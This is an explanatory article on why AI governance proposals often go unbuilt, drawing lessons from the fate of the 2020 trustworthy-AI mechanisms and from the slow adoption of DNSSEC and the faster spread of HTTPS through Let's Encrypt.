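# Why many AI governance proposals are never built, and what that costs

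## What it means for a governance proposal to be built

AI governance covers the laws, institutions, company practices and technical systems that people use to try to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Much of it consists of proposals. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "proposal" for any plan to secure AI's benefits and limit its risks by governing its development or deployment, and says such a plan should have at least a goal and a means of reaching it. Researchers, companies and officials have proposed identifiers for AI agents (systems that take actions such as making purchases, with limited human steering), registers of the largest training runs, location checks for AI chips, and independent audits of the companies that make the most capable models. Some of these now exist, some exist in a smaller form than their proposers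 wanted, and many never got past a document. It is hard to say how many, partly because people use "built" for anything from a published draft to a rule that inspectors enforce.

### From paper to enforced use

A proposal that reaches enforcement passes through six stages. It begins as a paper that describes the idea. Someone then writes a specification, a document precise enough for independent parties to build compatible systems from it. Next, someone (often the same people) writes working code. Free code that shows how a specification runs, and that others can copy, is called a reference implementation. The fourth stage is the first outside deployment, when someone other than the proposers puts the system to real use. The system may later become a default, which people get without asking, or a mandate, which the law requires them to adopt. In the last stage, enforced use, someone checks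 for compliance, and those who do not comply face penalties. For laws and institutions, an audit standard takes the place of the specification, and a staffed registry takes the place of working code.

Proposals have stopped at each of these points. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of confidence that an audit of an AI company could provide, and judge that nobody can yet carry out the top two, which exist only on paper. The flow label, a field in the header of the internet protocol IPv6, remained a specification for years. Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, cites it as a feature that designers added for future use without an adequate sense of what that use would be. Secure enclaves for machine learning, walled-off areas of a chip that protect data and models from the rest of the machine, had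 reached working code by 2020. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, cite a test in which one pass through the training data took 12.9 minutes inside an enclave and 12.3 minutes outside. But the test ran on an ordinary processor, and developers were already moving their largest jobs to specialised chips that had no enclaves.

Inter-domain multicast went one stage further. It lets a sender transmit a single stream that routers copy to many receivers across different operators' networks. Volunteers ran it over an experimental network called the MBone, but Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, class it as unsuccessful after a long trial. New York City's audit law for hiring software has largely stayed at the mandate stage, since few employers have visibly complied. The end of analogue television broadcasts in the United States,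 which the federal regulator set for June 12, 2009, completed every stage.

The order can vary. SSH, the standard tool for logging in to a remote computer, had open code and many users before it had an open specification. An early stop also does not prove much by itself. Thaler and Aboba list three signs of failure (no mainstream implementations, no deployment, no use) but note that every new protocol shows all three on the day it is published. They would wait five to ten years before judging a protocol. Most of the AI proposals in the following cases are younger than that, or only just old enough.

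Why a proposal stopped also matters. Strictly speaking, a proposal is abandoned when it is withdrawn or repealed, or when nobody works on it or uses it for a long time. OpenAI's 2023 plan for managing frontier risks assigned the alignment of superintelligent systems to a "Superalignment" team. Narayanan and colleagues note that the team has since disbanded, which left that part of the plan without the people who were to carry it out.

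Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports his objection that the bill set stringent standards based on model size without enough regard to whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. A narrower bill, SB 53, became law in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving government bodies the means to verify their claims. A researcher could reasonably count the two bills as one failure and one success, or as a single proposal that succeeded in reduced form, and any failure rate for AI governance will depend on choices like this one.

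Events can also overtake a proposal. People still needed to deliver the same content to many recipients, which was multicast's purpose, but application developers did it by sending separate copies through their own networks. And some authors never expect anyone to follow their text to the letter, so it would be a mistake to score their proposals against the literal wording. Nobody kept to the timeline in an early plan for moving the internet to IPv6, yet the plan's phases fed into the coordinated launch events that did take place. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues call their own auditing scheme "deliberately ambitious".

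### The ten mechanisms of 2020

There is no known full count of AI governance proposals and what became of them. A list fixed before anyone knew the outcomes at least prevents a writer from picking the failures afterwards. The 2020 report by Brundage and 58 co-authors provides such a list, with ten mechanisms to help outsiders check what AI developers say about their systems: four institutional, three in software and three in hardware.

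The evidence on what became of them is uneven. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, December 2021) revisited seven of the ten and left out the hardware. The evidence on auditing and incident reporting runs to 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states with incident-reporting laws. Each row below therefore gives a proposal's status as of the year shown.

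| Mechanism | What the 2020 report recommended | Latest dated status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party auditing | A task force to research how to conduct and fund audits | 2026: annual audits mandatory in Illinois, starting in 2028 | Levi and colleagues |
| Red team exercises (staged attacks to find flaws) | Run them and share methods | 2023: OpenAI's risk plan includes outside red-teamers and a standing network | Narayanan and colleagues |
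| Bias and safety bounties | Pilot them | 2021: Twitter offers bounties for biases in its image-cropping algorithm | Avin and colleagues |
| Sharing of AI incidents | Share more, through collaborative channels | 2026: reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois | AEI |
| Audit trails (logs of development and operation) | Standards bodies to set requirements for safety-critical uses | 2021: no standards across the range of AI uses; some work for vehicles | Avin and colleagues |
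| Interpretability | Fund research that helps risk assessment and audits | 2021: research growing; common standards still lacking | Avin and colleagues |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Develop and share tools, with common performance measures | 2021: open-source projects growing; standard libraries lacking | Avin and colleagues |
| Secure hardware for machine learning | Add security features to AI chips, or agree on best practice | 2020 baseline only: enclaves on general-purpose chips | Brundage and colleagues, 2020 |
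| High-precision compute measurement | One or more labs to account for one project in great detail | 2020 baseline only: no standard method of reporting | Brundage and colleagues, 2020 |
| Computing power for academics | Governments to increase funding substantially | 2020 baseline only: wide gap between industry and universities | Brundage and colleagues, 2020 |

Two of the ten proposals, audits and incident sharing, now rest on a legal duty somewhere in the United States. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and its audit obligations a year later, so at the end of 2026 no developer yet owes the state an audit. On incident sharing, the 2020 proposal was for developers to publish case studies that others could learn from, with a neutral third party collecting and anonymising the sensitive ones.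 The Illinois law instead requires developers to notify a state emergency agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). A state agency may learn a great deal from these notices, but other developers learn only what the state passes on.

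The answer also depends on what counts as "built". Several of the 2020 recommendations required very little. Twitter's contest satisfies the advice to pilot a bounty, although one company's contest doesn't make bounties normal practice in the industry, and a recommendation to support interpretability research was almost certain to be met. If "built" means that most intended users have deployed the mechanism, none of the ten rows contains a figure that would establish this.

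Ten items cannot settle the larger question. The 2020 report covers mechanisms in which its authors had expertise and for which a 2019 workshop had found concrete next steps, so the list probably leans towards the feasible. Even if the list were a random sample, two successes in ten would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval). A status recorded in 2020 or 2021 doesn't cover the five or six years since. The list also doesn't show whether the report led to either success, since legislators may have required incident reports without having heard of it.

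### Who pays and who gains

Incident sharing illustrates the simplest economic obstacle. A company that reports its own system's misbehaviour gets all the bad publicity, even though everyone else can learn from the report. Avin and colleagues call this a classic collective action problem, and add that it is worse when a company cannot trust its competitors to report too.

Suppose ten developers each have one incident to report. A developer that reports loses 5 units, and each of the other nine gains 1. Every report is worth making for the group, since it produces a total gain of 9 for a loss of 5. But a developer that reports alone just loses 5. If all ten report, each gains 9 from the others' reports and loses 5 from its own, so it ends up 4 ahead. Even then, any one of them would do better to keep quiet, since it would still gain 9 and lose nothing. So a practice can be good for everyone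 and still not start, because each party that has to act may lose more than it gains by acting.

A second difficulty comes from network effects, where the value of adopting something rises with the number of others who have adopted it. Write *c* for the cost of adopting, *s* for the benefit a party gets when nobody else has adopted, and *v* for the extra benefit from each other adopter. With *n* other adopters the net value is

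*s* + *vn* − *c*.

If *s* is larger than *c*, a party gains by adopting first. This is the strong form of incremental deployability, which means that one party can adopt and benefit before others do. If *s* is smaller than *c*, a party gains only once *n* exceeds (*c* − *s*)/*v*. With a cost *c* of 10, a lone benefit *s* of 2 and a benefit *v* of 0.5 from each other adopter, a party breaks even when 16 others have adopted. Early adopters lose until enough others join, and they have no assurance that others will. Thaler considers this the more common situation for internet technology and notes that the natural response is to delay.

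There are several ways out, and each changes a different term of the sum. Free code lowers *c*. A design that is useful to a lone adopter raises *s*. Coordination raises *n* all at once. Thaler credits the success of World IPv6 Launch largely to the Internet Society, a non-profit that got competing companies to switch in the same period, so that none had to fear losing customers to a rival that had waited. A mandate adds a penalty for staying out, but companies multiply that penalty by the chance of having to pay it, so a mandate that nobody enforces barely changes the calculation.

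Retrofits, which are safeguards added to a system already in wide use, also require a difficult transition. Engineers can switch everyone over on a single "flag day", which becomes impractical as the number of parties grows, or they can run the old and new systems side by side. Running both means paying for two systems, and the old one may keep spreading in the meantime. Security also suffers, because an attacker can target whichever system is weaker.

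### RFC 5218 and the record of internet protocols

*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* is the fullest practical account of why some shared technical systems spread. Thaler and Aboba wrote it for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on the internet's technical direction, and based its conclusions on eight case studies. It appeared in July 2008 as RFC 5218, part of the numbered series in which internet engineers publish specifications and advice.

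They name seven factors in initial success:

- positive net value, meaning that the protocol meets a real need at a cost below the benefit;
- incremental deployability;
- freely available code;
- freedom from legal and financial restrictions on use;
- an open specification;
- an open process for maintaining it;
- good technical design.

The costs they have in mind go well beyond equipment, to include retraining, interference with existing operations, and damage to somebody's business model. Multicast imposed the last of these. Many network operators charged customers by the bandwidth they consumed, and multicast let customers consume less while the operators' routers did more work. The benefit went mainly to the applications. The authors therefore advise that every organisation that has to change something should get significant net value from it.

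Of the seven factors, meeting a real need and being incrementally deployable matter most. Open code and open specifications make the most difference when rival proposals are otherwise comparable. Technical quality had little effect on initial success. IPX, a networking protocol from the company Novell, was arguably a better design than IPv4, which still carries much of the internet's traffic. But IPv4 had free code, funded by a US government research agency, and IPX did not. Neither protocol could be deployed incrementally, but that mattered less than usual because there were so few machines at the time that everyone could change over together, which is a reason to settle such things early.

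Thaler and Aboba also distinguish basic success from "wild" success. A protocol succeeds if people use it for its original purpose and at the scale its designers intended. It succeeds wildly if it far exceeds the plan in purpose, scale, or both, as HTTP did when it went from fetching web pages to carrying all kinds of other services. Different qualities matter for wild success: room for extensions, no built-in limit on growth, and adequate protection against attack. Security hardly affects basic success, because attackers take little interest in a protocol until many people use it. HTTP, for example, at first had no way to keep a credit card number confidential. A wildly successful protocol can collapse under attacks or traffic that its designers never planned for, and the danger is greatest if it has security flaws and no room for extension.

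This evidence is only suggestive, because the authors picked the eight cases to illustrate factors they already thought important and then judged in hindsight whether each factor had been present. Statistical studies of internet standards have since tested some of the factors on larger samples.

The comparison with AI governance is also imperfect, because HTTP and SSH gave the people who installed them something they wanted for themselves, while an incident report or an outside audit mostly serves people other than the company that pays for it. The first factor on Thaler and Aboba's list will therefore often be missing for the party whose cooperation a proposal needs. They address this situation only briefly, noting that governments can supply incentives or penalties and giving mandatory encryption algorithms and a Japanese subsidy programme for IPv6 as examples.

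## DNSSEC, the security upgrade for domain names

DNSSEC (Domain Name System Security Extensions) lets a computer check that the address it receives for a website is the one the site's owner published. It has much of what RFC 5218 recommends, including an open specification and free code. But CircleID's *How DNS Hosting Defaults Shape DNSSEC Adoption* reports that an October 2026 survey of 257 million domains found DNSSEC working on only 5 per cent, nearly thirty years after the first specification.

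### How a forged answer works

The domain name system (DNS) is a directory that translates names such as www.example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use to reach each other. Its records are divided into a hierarchy of zones. The root zone, at the top, holds the addresses of the servers for top-level domains such as com and uk. The com zone holds the addresses of the servers for example.com, and the owner of example.com publishes the address of www.example.com. A user's device normally sends its request to a resolver, a server run by an internet provider or a company such as Cloudflare. The resolver looks up the name by working down from the root, returns the address, and keeps a copy in a cache for the next user who requests the same name.

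The original design, from the 1980s, gives a resolver no way to verify what it receives. The resolver can only check that a reply appears to come from the server it queried, which an attacker can fake, according to *DNSSEC* by ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's names. In an attack called cache poisoning, a false reply arrives first and the resolver accepts and stores it. Everyone who uses that resolver then goes to the attacker's server until the stored entry expires. Someone on the path between user and resolver, such as the operator of a rogue wireless access point, can also rewrite answers directly. Governments routinely do this to block websites, as APNIC's *DNSSEC validation revisited* (2020) points out.

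### How DNSSEC stops it

DNSSEC adds digital signatures to DNS records. The operator of each zone keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The operator signs each set of records with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the records have not changed since.

An attacker could still sign false records with a key of their own, so a resolver also has to know which key is genuine. The parent zone provides this information. The owner of example.com sends a fingerprint of the public key up to com, and com publishes the fingerprint under its own signature. Since the root has no parent, resolver software comes with the root's public key already installed. A resolver looking for www.example.com then proceeds as follows:

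1. It gets the fingerprint of com's key from the root, and checks the root's signature on it with the installed key.
2. It fetches com's public key and confirms that it matches the fingerprint. It uses this key to check com's signature on the fingerprint for example.com.
3. It fetches example.com's public key, confirms the match, and uses the key to check the signature on the address of www.example.com.
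4. If every check succeeds, it returns the address. If any check fails, it returns an error and the user cannot reach the site.

An attacker cannot get around this by removing the signatures, because a resolver that finds the fingerprint in com expects them. If the parent zone has no fingerprint, the resolver accepts unsigned answers as it always did, so an owner who signs every record but never gets the fingerprint to the parent gains no protection. The system also signs statements that a record does not exist, so that an attacker cannot hide a real one.

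DNSSEC protects only the directory and doesn't encrypt anything. The 1997 specification warned that an impostor could still intercept traffic sent to a correct address.

### From the first specification to a signed root

A researcher reported the cache-poisoning weakness in 1990, according to *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024), an essay by Geoff Huston, chief scientist at APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, had a draft remedy in 1994 and published the first DNSSEC specification in January 1997, but hardly anyone deployed it. In 2005 the IETF published a revised version with the fingerprint arrangement described above, which operators still use.

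In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a much more effective way to poison caches. Attackers previously had to wait for a stored entry to expire before trying again, but Kaminsky's method let them try as often as they liked. Software makers responded by making resolvers' queries harder to guess, which made forgery from a distance much harder but doesn't stop someone who can see the query. The scare gave DNSSEC its strongest push. The first generic top-level domain was signed by February 2009 and the root in 2010, so one installed key could now anchor the whole chain. In CircleID's *The Excruciating Slow Rise of DNSSEC*, Roy Arends of ICANN recalls thinking at that point, after ten years of work on the protocol, that the job was done.

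### What the published rates count

Published uptake rates for DNSSEC run from about 1 per cent to over 90 per cent, mostly because they measure different things. *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals* (Misell, Steurer and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent academic survey, covers 287.6 million domains directly under signed top-level domains. Of these, 93.2 per cent had no DNSSEC, 5.5 per cent had it working, 1.1 per cent had signatures but no fingerprint in the parent zone, and 0.2 per cent failed the checks.

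Uptake is nearly complete at the top of the hierarchy. Lewis (2024), in *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?*, cites estimates that over 90 per cent of the root, top-level and other infrastructure zones are signed.

The figure of about a third is a share of users. Huston's *Some DNSSEC Measurements* (2025) explains that APNIC counts people whose resolvers check signatures, not the resolvers or the signed names. *Designed to protect, difficult to deploy* (2026), from Qrator Labs, which sells network protection, puts the rate at about 35 per cent. Slashdot's *DNS Security is Important But DNSSEC May Be a Failed Experiment* reports an Internet Society figure of "34% deployment", which is almost certainly the share of users but could lead a reader to think that a third of all domains are signed.

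| What is counted | Rate | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains under generic endings such as .com, with a chain that checks out | 5.0% | October 2026 | CircleID |
| Domains directly under signed top-level domains, correctly signed | 5.5% | April 2025 | Misell and colleagues |
| The million most popular domains, correctly signed | 9.4% | 2024 | APNIC |
| Root, top-level and other infrastructure zones, signed | over 90% | 2024 | Lewis |
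| Users behind resolvers that check | about 35% | 2026 | Qrator Labs |
| Lookups in which a resolver actually checks a signature | about 1% | 2024 | APNIC |

The last row comes closest to measuring protection in use. Huston calculated it by multiplying the share of users who have a checking resolver, about one third, by the share of queries to Cloudflare's public resolver that were for signed names, 3.2 per cent. The result is about 1 per cent, assuming that users with checking resolvers look up signed names as often as everyone else does.

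DNSSEC protects users only when domains are signed and the signatures are checked, and a country can have one almost without the other. In Ghana, about 99 per cent of measured users can check signatures, but the national domain is unsigned, according to CircleID's *DNSSEC in Ghana*. Pakistan's national domain is now signed, but CircleID's *Pakistan’s .Pk Is Now DNSSEC-Signed, but Only One Domain Validates* reports that a scan of 158,561 domains beneath it found only one with a complete chain of trust.

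Uptake has grown slowly. Misell and colleagues compare their figure of 5.5 per cent with 0.6 to 1.0 per cent in a 2017 study. The earlier study covered fewer kinds of domain, but the 5.5 per cent agrees with the registry's figures for .com and .net, so the growth is probably real.

### Why low uptake can last

Turning on signature checking in a common resolver program takes one line of configuration. One reason *DNSSEC Deployment Challenges* (Huston, 2016) gives for leaving it off is that too few names are signed for checking to make a difference. Domain owners can likewise complain that too few resolvers check signatures.

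An example with invented numbers shows why this can go on for decades. Let *r* be the share of users whose resolvers check signatures, and *d* the share of domains that are signed. Signing costs a domain owner 4 units a year and prevents harm worth 10 × *r*, since it protects only those users. Checking costs a resolver operator 3 units a year and is worth 10 × *d*. An owner therefore gains by signing only if *r* is above 40 per cent, and an operator gains by checking only if *d* is above 30 per cent.

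| Starting *r* | Starting *d* | Owner's net gain | Resolver operator's net gain | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1 − 4 = −3 | 0.5 − 3 = −2.5 | Both give up, and uptake falls to zero |
| 60% | 50% | 6 − 4 = 2 | 5 − 3 = 2 | Both join, and uptake rises to 100% |
| 60% | 10% | 6 − 4 = 2 | 1 − 3 = −2 | Uptake rises if owners react first and falls if resolver operators do |

No adoption and full adoption are both stable. The first domain owner to sign loses 4 and gains nothing. Once everyone has adopted, an owner who stops signing avoids that loss of 4 but gives up a benefit of 10. Everyone is better off under full adoption, where owners net 6 and resolver operators net 7, but no party can bring it about alone.

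Real uptake has settled between the two extremes, partly because owners and operators differ in their costs and in how much they have to lose. Near the threshold, a small payment can change an owner's decision. At an *r* of 35 per cent, signing is worth 3.5 to the owner in the example and costs 4, so a discount of 1 would make signing worthwhile.

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) makes this argument formally, with a tipping point beyond which adoption sustains itself. It compares domain owners and users to video rental shops and owners of video recorders, two groups that needed each other.

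Ozment and Schechter also identify a disadvantage specific to systems that authenticate messages. Someone who receives an unsigned message can't tell whether it is forged or comes from an honest sender who hasn't adopted the system. Accepting all unsigned messages gives up the protection, and rejecting them all cuts off everyone who hasn't adopted. DNSSEC avoids this dilemma because the parent domain's signed records show which domains should have signatures. They hoped that other protocols could use DNSSEC the same way. For example, a company could publish a signed statement that its website always authenticates itself, and browsers could then refuse unauthenticated connections to it.

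They considered mandates, subsidies, coordination and bundling DNSSEC with other useful technology as ways to get past the tipping point. They ruled out a mandate for everyone because no government could impose one worldwide. The US government was already moving towards requiring DNSSEC in some of its agencies and was paying for free software. They expected these measures, combined with bundling, to be enough for widespread adoption "by those who would benefit from it", though they would not say how soon.

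Twenty years later, about one domain in twenty uses DNSSEC. Ozment and Schechter's forecast was clearly too hopeful, though it is hard to refute outright because those who haven't adopted DNSSEC might not benefit from it. They were right that the root and the registries, the organisations that run top-level domains, did not face a network effect and would respond to a mandate or the threat of one. Almost all of those zones are now signed, but most owners of the domains beneath them, who did face the network effect, have not signed theirs.

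### Registrars, discounts and defaults

The fingerprint has to reach the registry, and only the registrar, the company that sold the domain, can deliver it. If a registrar doesn't accept fingerprints, its customers can't use DNSSEC. Ozment and Schechter expected registrars to wait for customers to ask for DNSSEC.

Taejoong Chung and colleagues tested this by buying domains from 20 popular registrars, which together covered 54.3 per cent of .com, .net and .org domains (*Why DNSSEC deployment remains so low*, APNIC, 2017). Only three supported DNSSEC on domains whose DNS they ran themselves, and only one of these turned it on by default, on certain plans. Eleven, including those three, accepted fingerprints from customers who ran their DNS elsewhere, although three of the eleven took them by email. The other nine did not support DNSSEC at all.

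According to CircleID's *Registrars Must Offer DNSSEC, but Fewer Than One in Ten Use It*, ICANN's 2013 agreement requires every accredited registrar to accept DNSSEC data from customers and pass it on. Four years later, nearly half of the registrars in Chung's sample were apparently not doing this. The agreement doesn't cover a registrar's own website, and in June 2025 only 66 of 698 registrars had a fingerprint for theirs.

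Discounts changed some registrars' behaviour. The Dutch registry gave registrars a discount of €0.28 a year for each correctly signed .nl domain, and the Swedish registry gave 10 kronor (about $1.10) for each .se domain. KPN, a Dutch registrar, and Loopia, a Swedish one, both published keys and signatures for all their customers' domains. But KPN completed the last step, sending the fingerprint, only for .nl, and Loopia only for .se. Both could plainly have done it for all their domains, so the discounts most likely explain the difference.

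Chung also compared prices. OVH, a French company, offered DNSSEC free to customers who asked for it, and over 25 per cent of its domains had it. GoDaddy charged $35 a year, and 0.02 per cent of its domains had it. The 2026 survey suggests that making DNSSEC free isn't enough for wide adoption. Cloudflare and Namecheap offer it as a free setting, which customers have turned on for 2.3 and 1.6 per cent of domains respectively. GoDaddy now gives each account a few free credits, and its rate is 0.3 per cent. Spaceship turns DNSSEC on automatically for new domains, and its rate is 89 per cent. Squarespace's rate is 97 per cent, which CircleID takes as a sign that it does the same. These companies' customers may differ, but hardly by enough to explain such large gaps.

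Four hosting companies account for about three-fifths of the 12.9 million working domains in that survey. The uptake rate therefore mostly reflects what a few companies have decided for their customers, and most domain owners have probably never considered whether to use DNSSEC.

### Outages from signing errors

When a signature is bad, a resolver cannot distinguish an attack from a clerical error, and it rejects the answer either way. Operators also have to replace their keys periodically, and a mistake during replacement can take a whole country's websites offline.

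On January 30, 2024, users lost access to many sites under Russia's .ru domain in a failure that lasted from 18:28 to 21:00 Moscow time. Technicians had begun one of the year's four planned changes of signing key on January 24, according to the Russian-language *Postmortem сбоя в ДВУ .RU 30.01.24* (2024). *DNSSEC Software Imperfection Became Reason of Runet Failure*, a statement by the registry, the Coordination Center for TLD .RU/.РФ, attributes the failure to a collision between keys. The Internet Society's *DNSSEC Failure Causes Massive Website Outages on Russian Internet* (2024) lists the search engine Yandex, Tinkoff Bank and the telecoms company MTS among those affected.

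Germany had a similar failure on May 5, 2026. During a routine key change, its registry published invalid signatures, which disrupted access to .de domains for about three hours, according to DENIC's *Analysis of the DNS outage on 5 May 2026* (2026). There are some 17.9 million .de domains, and Murphy (2026) notes in *DNSSEC claims another registry victim* that only users on networks that enforce the checks lost access. Cloudflare restored service for its own users by switching off checking for .de, and did the same in July when Albania's .al domain failed (Cloudflare, 2026). Switching off checking leaves users open to the forgeries that DNSSEC exists to prevent.

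Smaller mistakes can be just as disruptive for a single organisation. RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe, once made most of its own services unreachable for an hour and a half because someone typed 864,000 seconds instead of 86,400. When Slack had trouble signing slack.com, its engineers withdrew the fingerprint, but resolvers around the world could keep their stored copies for up to 24 hours. According to Qrator Labs, Slack had to get other companies to clear their caches.

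These failures also weaken the incentive to sign. A mistake cuts off only users whose resolvers check signatures, so the owner's expected loss grows with *r*, as the benefit does. If mistakes cost the owner in the invented example an average of 2 × *r* a year, signing is worth only 8 × *r*, and the share of checking users at which it pays rises from 40 to 50 per cent. Early adopters also risked losing users whose faulty resolvers could not reach a signed domain at all, a problem that Lian, Rescorla and colleagues (2013) investigated in *Measuring the Practical Impact of DNSSEC Deployment*.

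Advocates of DNSSEC object that critics list its outages without counting the many DNS failures that have nothing to do with it. The complaint is fair, since nobody seems to have published the two rates side by side. But errors are fairly common among domains that use DNSSEC. In the scan by Misell and colleagues, 640,000 domains failed the checks, which is a tiny share of all domains but one for every 25 on which DNSSEC worked.

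### Whether to give up on DNSSEC

Huston's 2024 essay made the deliberately provocative suggestion that the industry might drop DNSSEC in its current form. Its main argument is that the people who pay for DNSSEC aren't the people who benefit. Registries, hosting companies and resolver operators have to store and send the extra data, and Ozment and Schechter cite a study that found full deployment could double or triple the bandwidth a registry needs. A browser usually cannot tell whether the resolver checked anything, so it has to authenticate the website itself. It does this through HTTPS, which is about as old as DNSSEC but has spread much faster, and it then has little use for a second check on the address. Huston notes that the most heavily used names, including those that Google, Amazon and Microsoft use to deliver content, have no DNSSEC signatures.

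A 2012 specification called DANE could have changed this. It lets a website's owner publish the site's encryption key in the DNS, under DNSSEC's protection, so browsers would not need outside companies to vouch for the key. Huston thinks it might have succeeded if someone had proposed it in the mid-1990s. By the time a faster version appeared in 2021, the existing system was too entrenched to replace.

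Edward Lewis, a member of the team that first designed DNSSEC, accepts the economic argument but thinks the design is also to blame. In the 1990s the designers did not trust internet-connected servers to hold private keys, so they required operators to prepare every signature in advance. Operators can do this for names that exist, but they can't prepare a separate denial for every name that doesn't. DNSSEC therefore signs statements about the gaps between names, which makes replies larger and reveals more of the zone's contents than necessary.

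The designers also expected adoption to start with individual domains and spread upwards, perhaps reaching the root last, so they gave little attention to the link between parent and child domains, where many owners now get stuck. The operators who came to their early workshops were often programmers who could work around problems that would stop an ordinary administrator. Lewis would treat low uptake as a criticism of the design and collect objections from operators who know DNSSEC well and have decided against it.

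Arends and Barbara Jantzen, who handles communications at deSEC, a non-profit that promotes DNSSEC, put more weight on reputation. They say enthusiasts pushed the protocol on organisations that weren't ready, the resulting outages gave it a bad name, and people stopped noticing when it improved. Arends describes engineers who left a conference keen to deploy it, then met managers who had read the criticism online. This may well explain some hosting companies' decisions. It is less convincing for domain owners, since customers of Squarespace and GoDaddy can read the same criticism, yet their rates are 97 and 0.3 per cent. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story*, from August 2026, also disputes the emphasis on image and blames the work of changing keys and coordinating with registrars.

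The advocates' main practical hope is automation, and the IETF has published several specifications that let a registry collect fingerprints without the owner's help. Misell and colleagues found that the newest works well where companies have implemented it, but only about 303,000 of the domains they scanned could benefit. Most of the rest had no signatures for a registry to collect.

Jantzen also quotes Joe Abley of Cloudflare, who argues that DNSSEC can succeed as an option for those who need it, without everyone using it. ICANN set a more ambitious goal in 2019, when it called for full deployment across all domains. A few countries have come much closer to that goal. Jantzen points to Switzerland, the Czech Republic and Sweden, where registries have automated the process and both signing and checking are common. The Swiss and Swedish registries have also paid registrars to sign, so their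 success supports discounts at least as much as automation.

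## Web encryption and public certificate logs

Web encryption, like DNSSEC, was adopted slowly at first. Its specifications were ready by 2000, but more than fifteen years later most websites still sent their pages unencrypted. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that encrypted page visits in Google's Chrome browser rose from 30–45 per cent in 2015, depending on the operating system, to 95–99 per cent around 2020. Browser makers contributed to the rise, because they could put sites that did not adopt encryption at a disadvantage. A gatekeeper is a party that can refuse service to those who do not adopt, and DNSSEC never had one with power over domain owners.

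### What a certificate proves

HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages, sends everything in readable form. Anyone along the route, such as the operator of a wireless network, can read a page or change it before it arrives. HTTPS sends the same messages through an encrypted channel called TLS. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) lists three protections: outsiders cannot read the traffic, they cannot alter it, and the browser can confirm that it is connected to the right server. An eavesdropper can often still see which site a person is visiting, but not what they do there.

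Encryption doesn't protect someone who has connected to an impostor, so browsers use certificates to confirm a server's identity. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain name. Organisations called certificate authorities issue certificates after checking, at a minimum, that the applicant controls the domain. Each browser relies on a preinstalled list of authorities, and if a site's certificate doesn't lead back to one of them, the visitor sees a warning instead of the page. Browser and operating system makers decide which authorities are on the list, and they sometimes remove one for breaking the rules, according to Increment, a software magazine.

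### A seventeen-year delay

The IETF published TLS in 1999 and the specification for HTTPS in 2000. For years, websites used HTTPS mainly for payments, where the card industry's rules required it, according to *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), a study of what internet protocols can teach designers of AI agent protocols.

In February 2017, Felt and colleagues checked a Google list of 100 leading non-Google sites. Only 44 sent visitors to the encrypted version by default. Of about a million sites, 10 per cent did so, and 60 per cent had no working HTTPS. Even so, more than half of desktop browsing was already encrypted, because people spend much of their time on a few very large sites.

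The main obstacles to adopting HTTPS were the price of certificates and the work of installing them. The five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 in 2015 for a one-year, single-domain certificate, according to *Let's Encrypt* by Aas, Barnes and colleagues. Administrators often needed over an hour to install a certificate and had to repeat the work when it expired. Sites without HTTPS faced no visible penalty.

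HTTPS had one early advantage over DNSSEC, whose signatures are useless until resolvers check them. Browsers already checked certificates, so a site that installed one protected all its visitors at once, even if no other site did the same. For a small site, though, the benefit was usually less than the cost.

### Free certificates from Let's Encrypt

Let's Encrypt is a certificate authority that issues free certificates. A non-profit called the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) announced it in November 2014 and opened it to the public on December 3, 2015. Software on the website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge, such as placing a given file at a given address on the site. Once the file appears, Let's Encrypt issues the certificate, and the software installs it and later renews it, with no manual work on either side. The certificates last only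 90 days, partly to encourage site owners to automate.

Before Let's Encrypt, an authority called StartCom offered free certificates for non-commercial use, starting in 2011. But it charged customers to cancel one, which caused problems when a serious security bug forced many sites to do so. Aas and colleagues argue that free certificates and automation depend on each other. An authority that charges nothing can't pay people to review millions of applications, and a hosting company can't easily automate a process that involves a payment each time. About 200 hosting providers built Let's Encrypt into their systems, and some turned on HTTPS for every customer. One plug-in for cPanel, a control panel popular with hosting companies, had requested certificates for about half of all domains Let's Encrypt covered. Defaults at hosting companies evidently mattered as much here as they do for DNSSEC.

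The new authority also had to get browsers to accept its certificates. Buying an existing authority's place on browsers' lists of trusted authorities would have cost an estimated $1 million to $8 million. Instead, IdenTrust, an established authority, agreed in October 2014 to vouch for Let's Encrypt with its own signature, so the certificates worked in nearly every browser from the start. ISRG (2025) says it could not have launched the service otherwise. DANE, the proposal to publish websites' keys through DNSSEC, had no similar way to work in existing browsers. No major browser supported it, so websites had no reason to use it, and browser makers had no reason to add support without websites using it.

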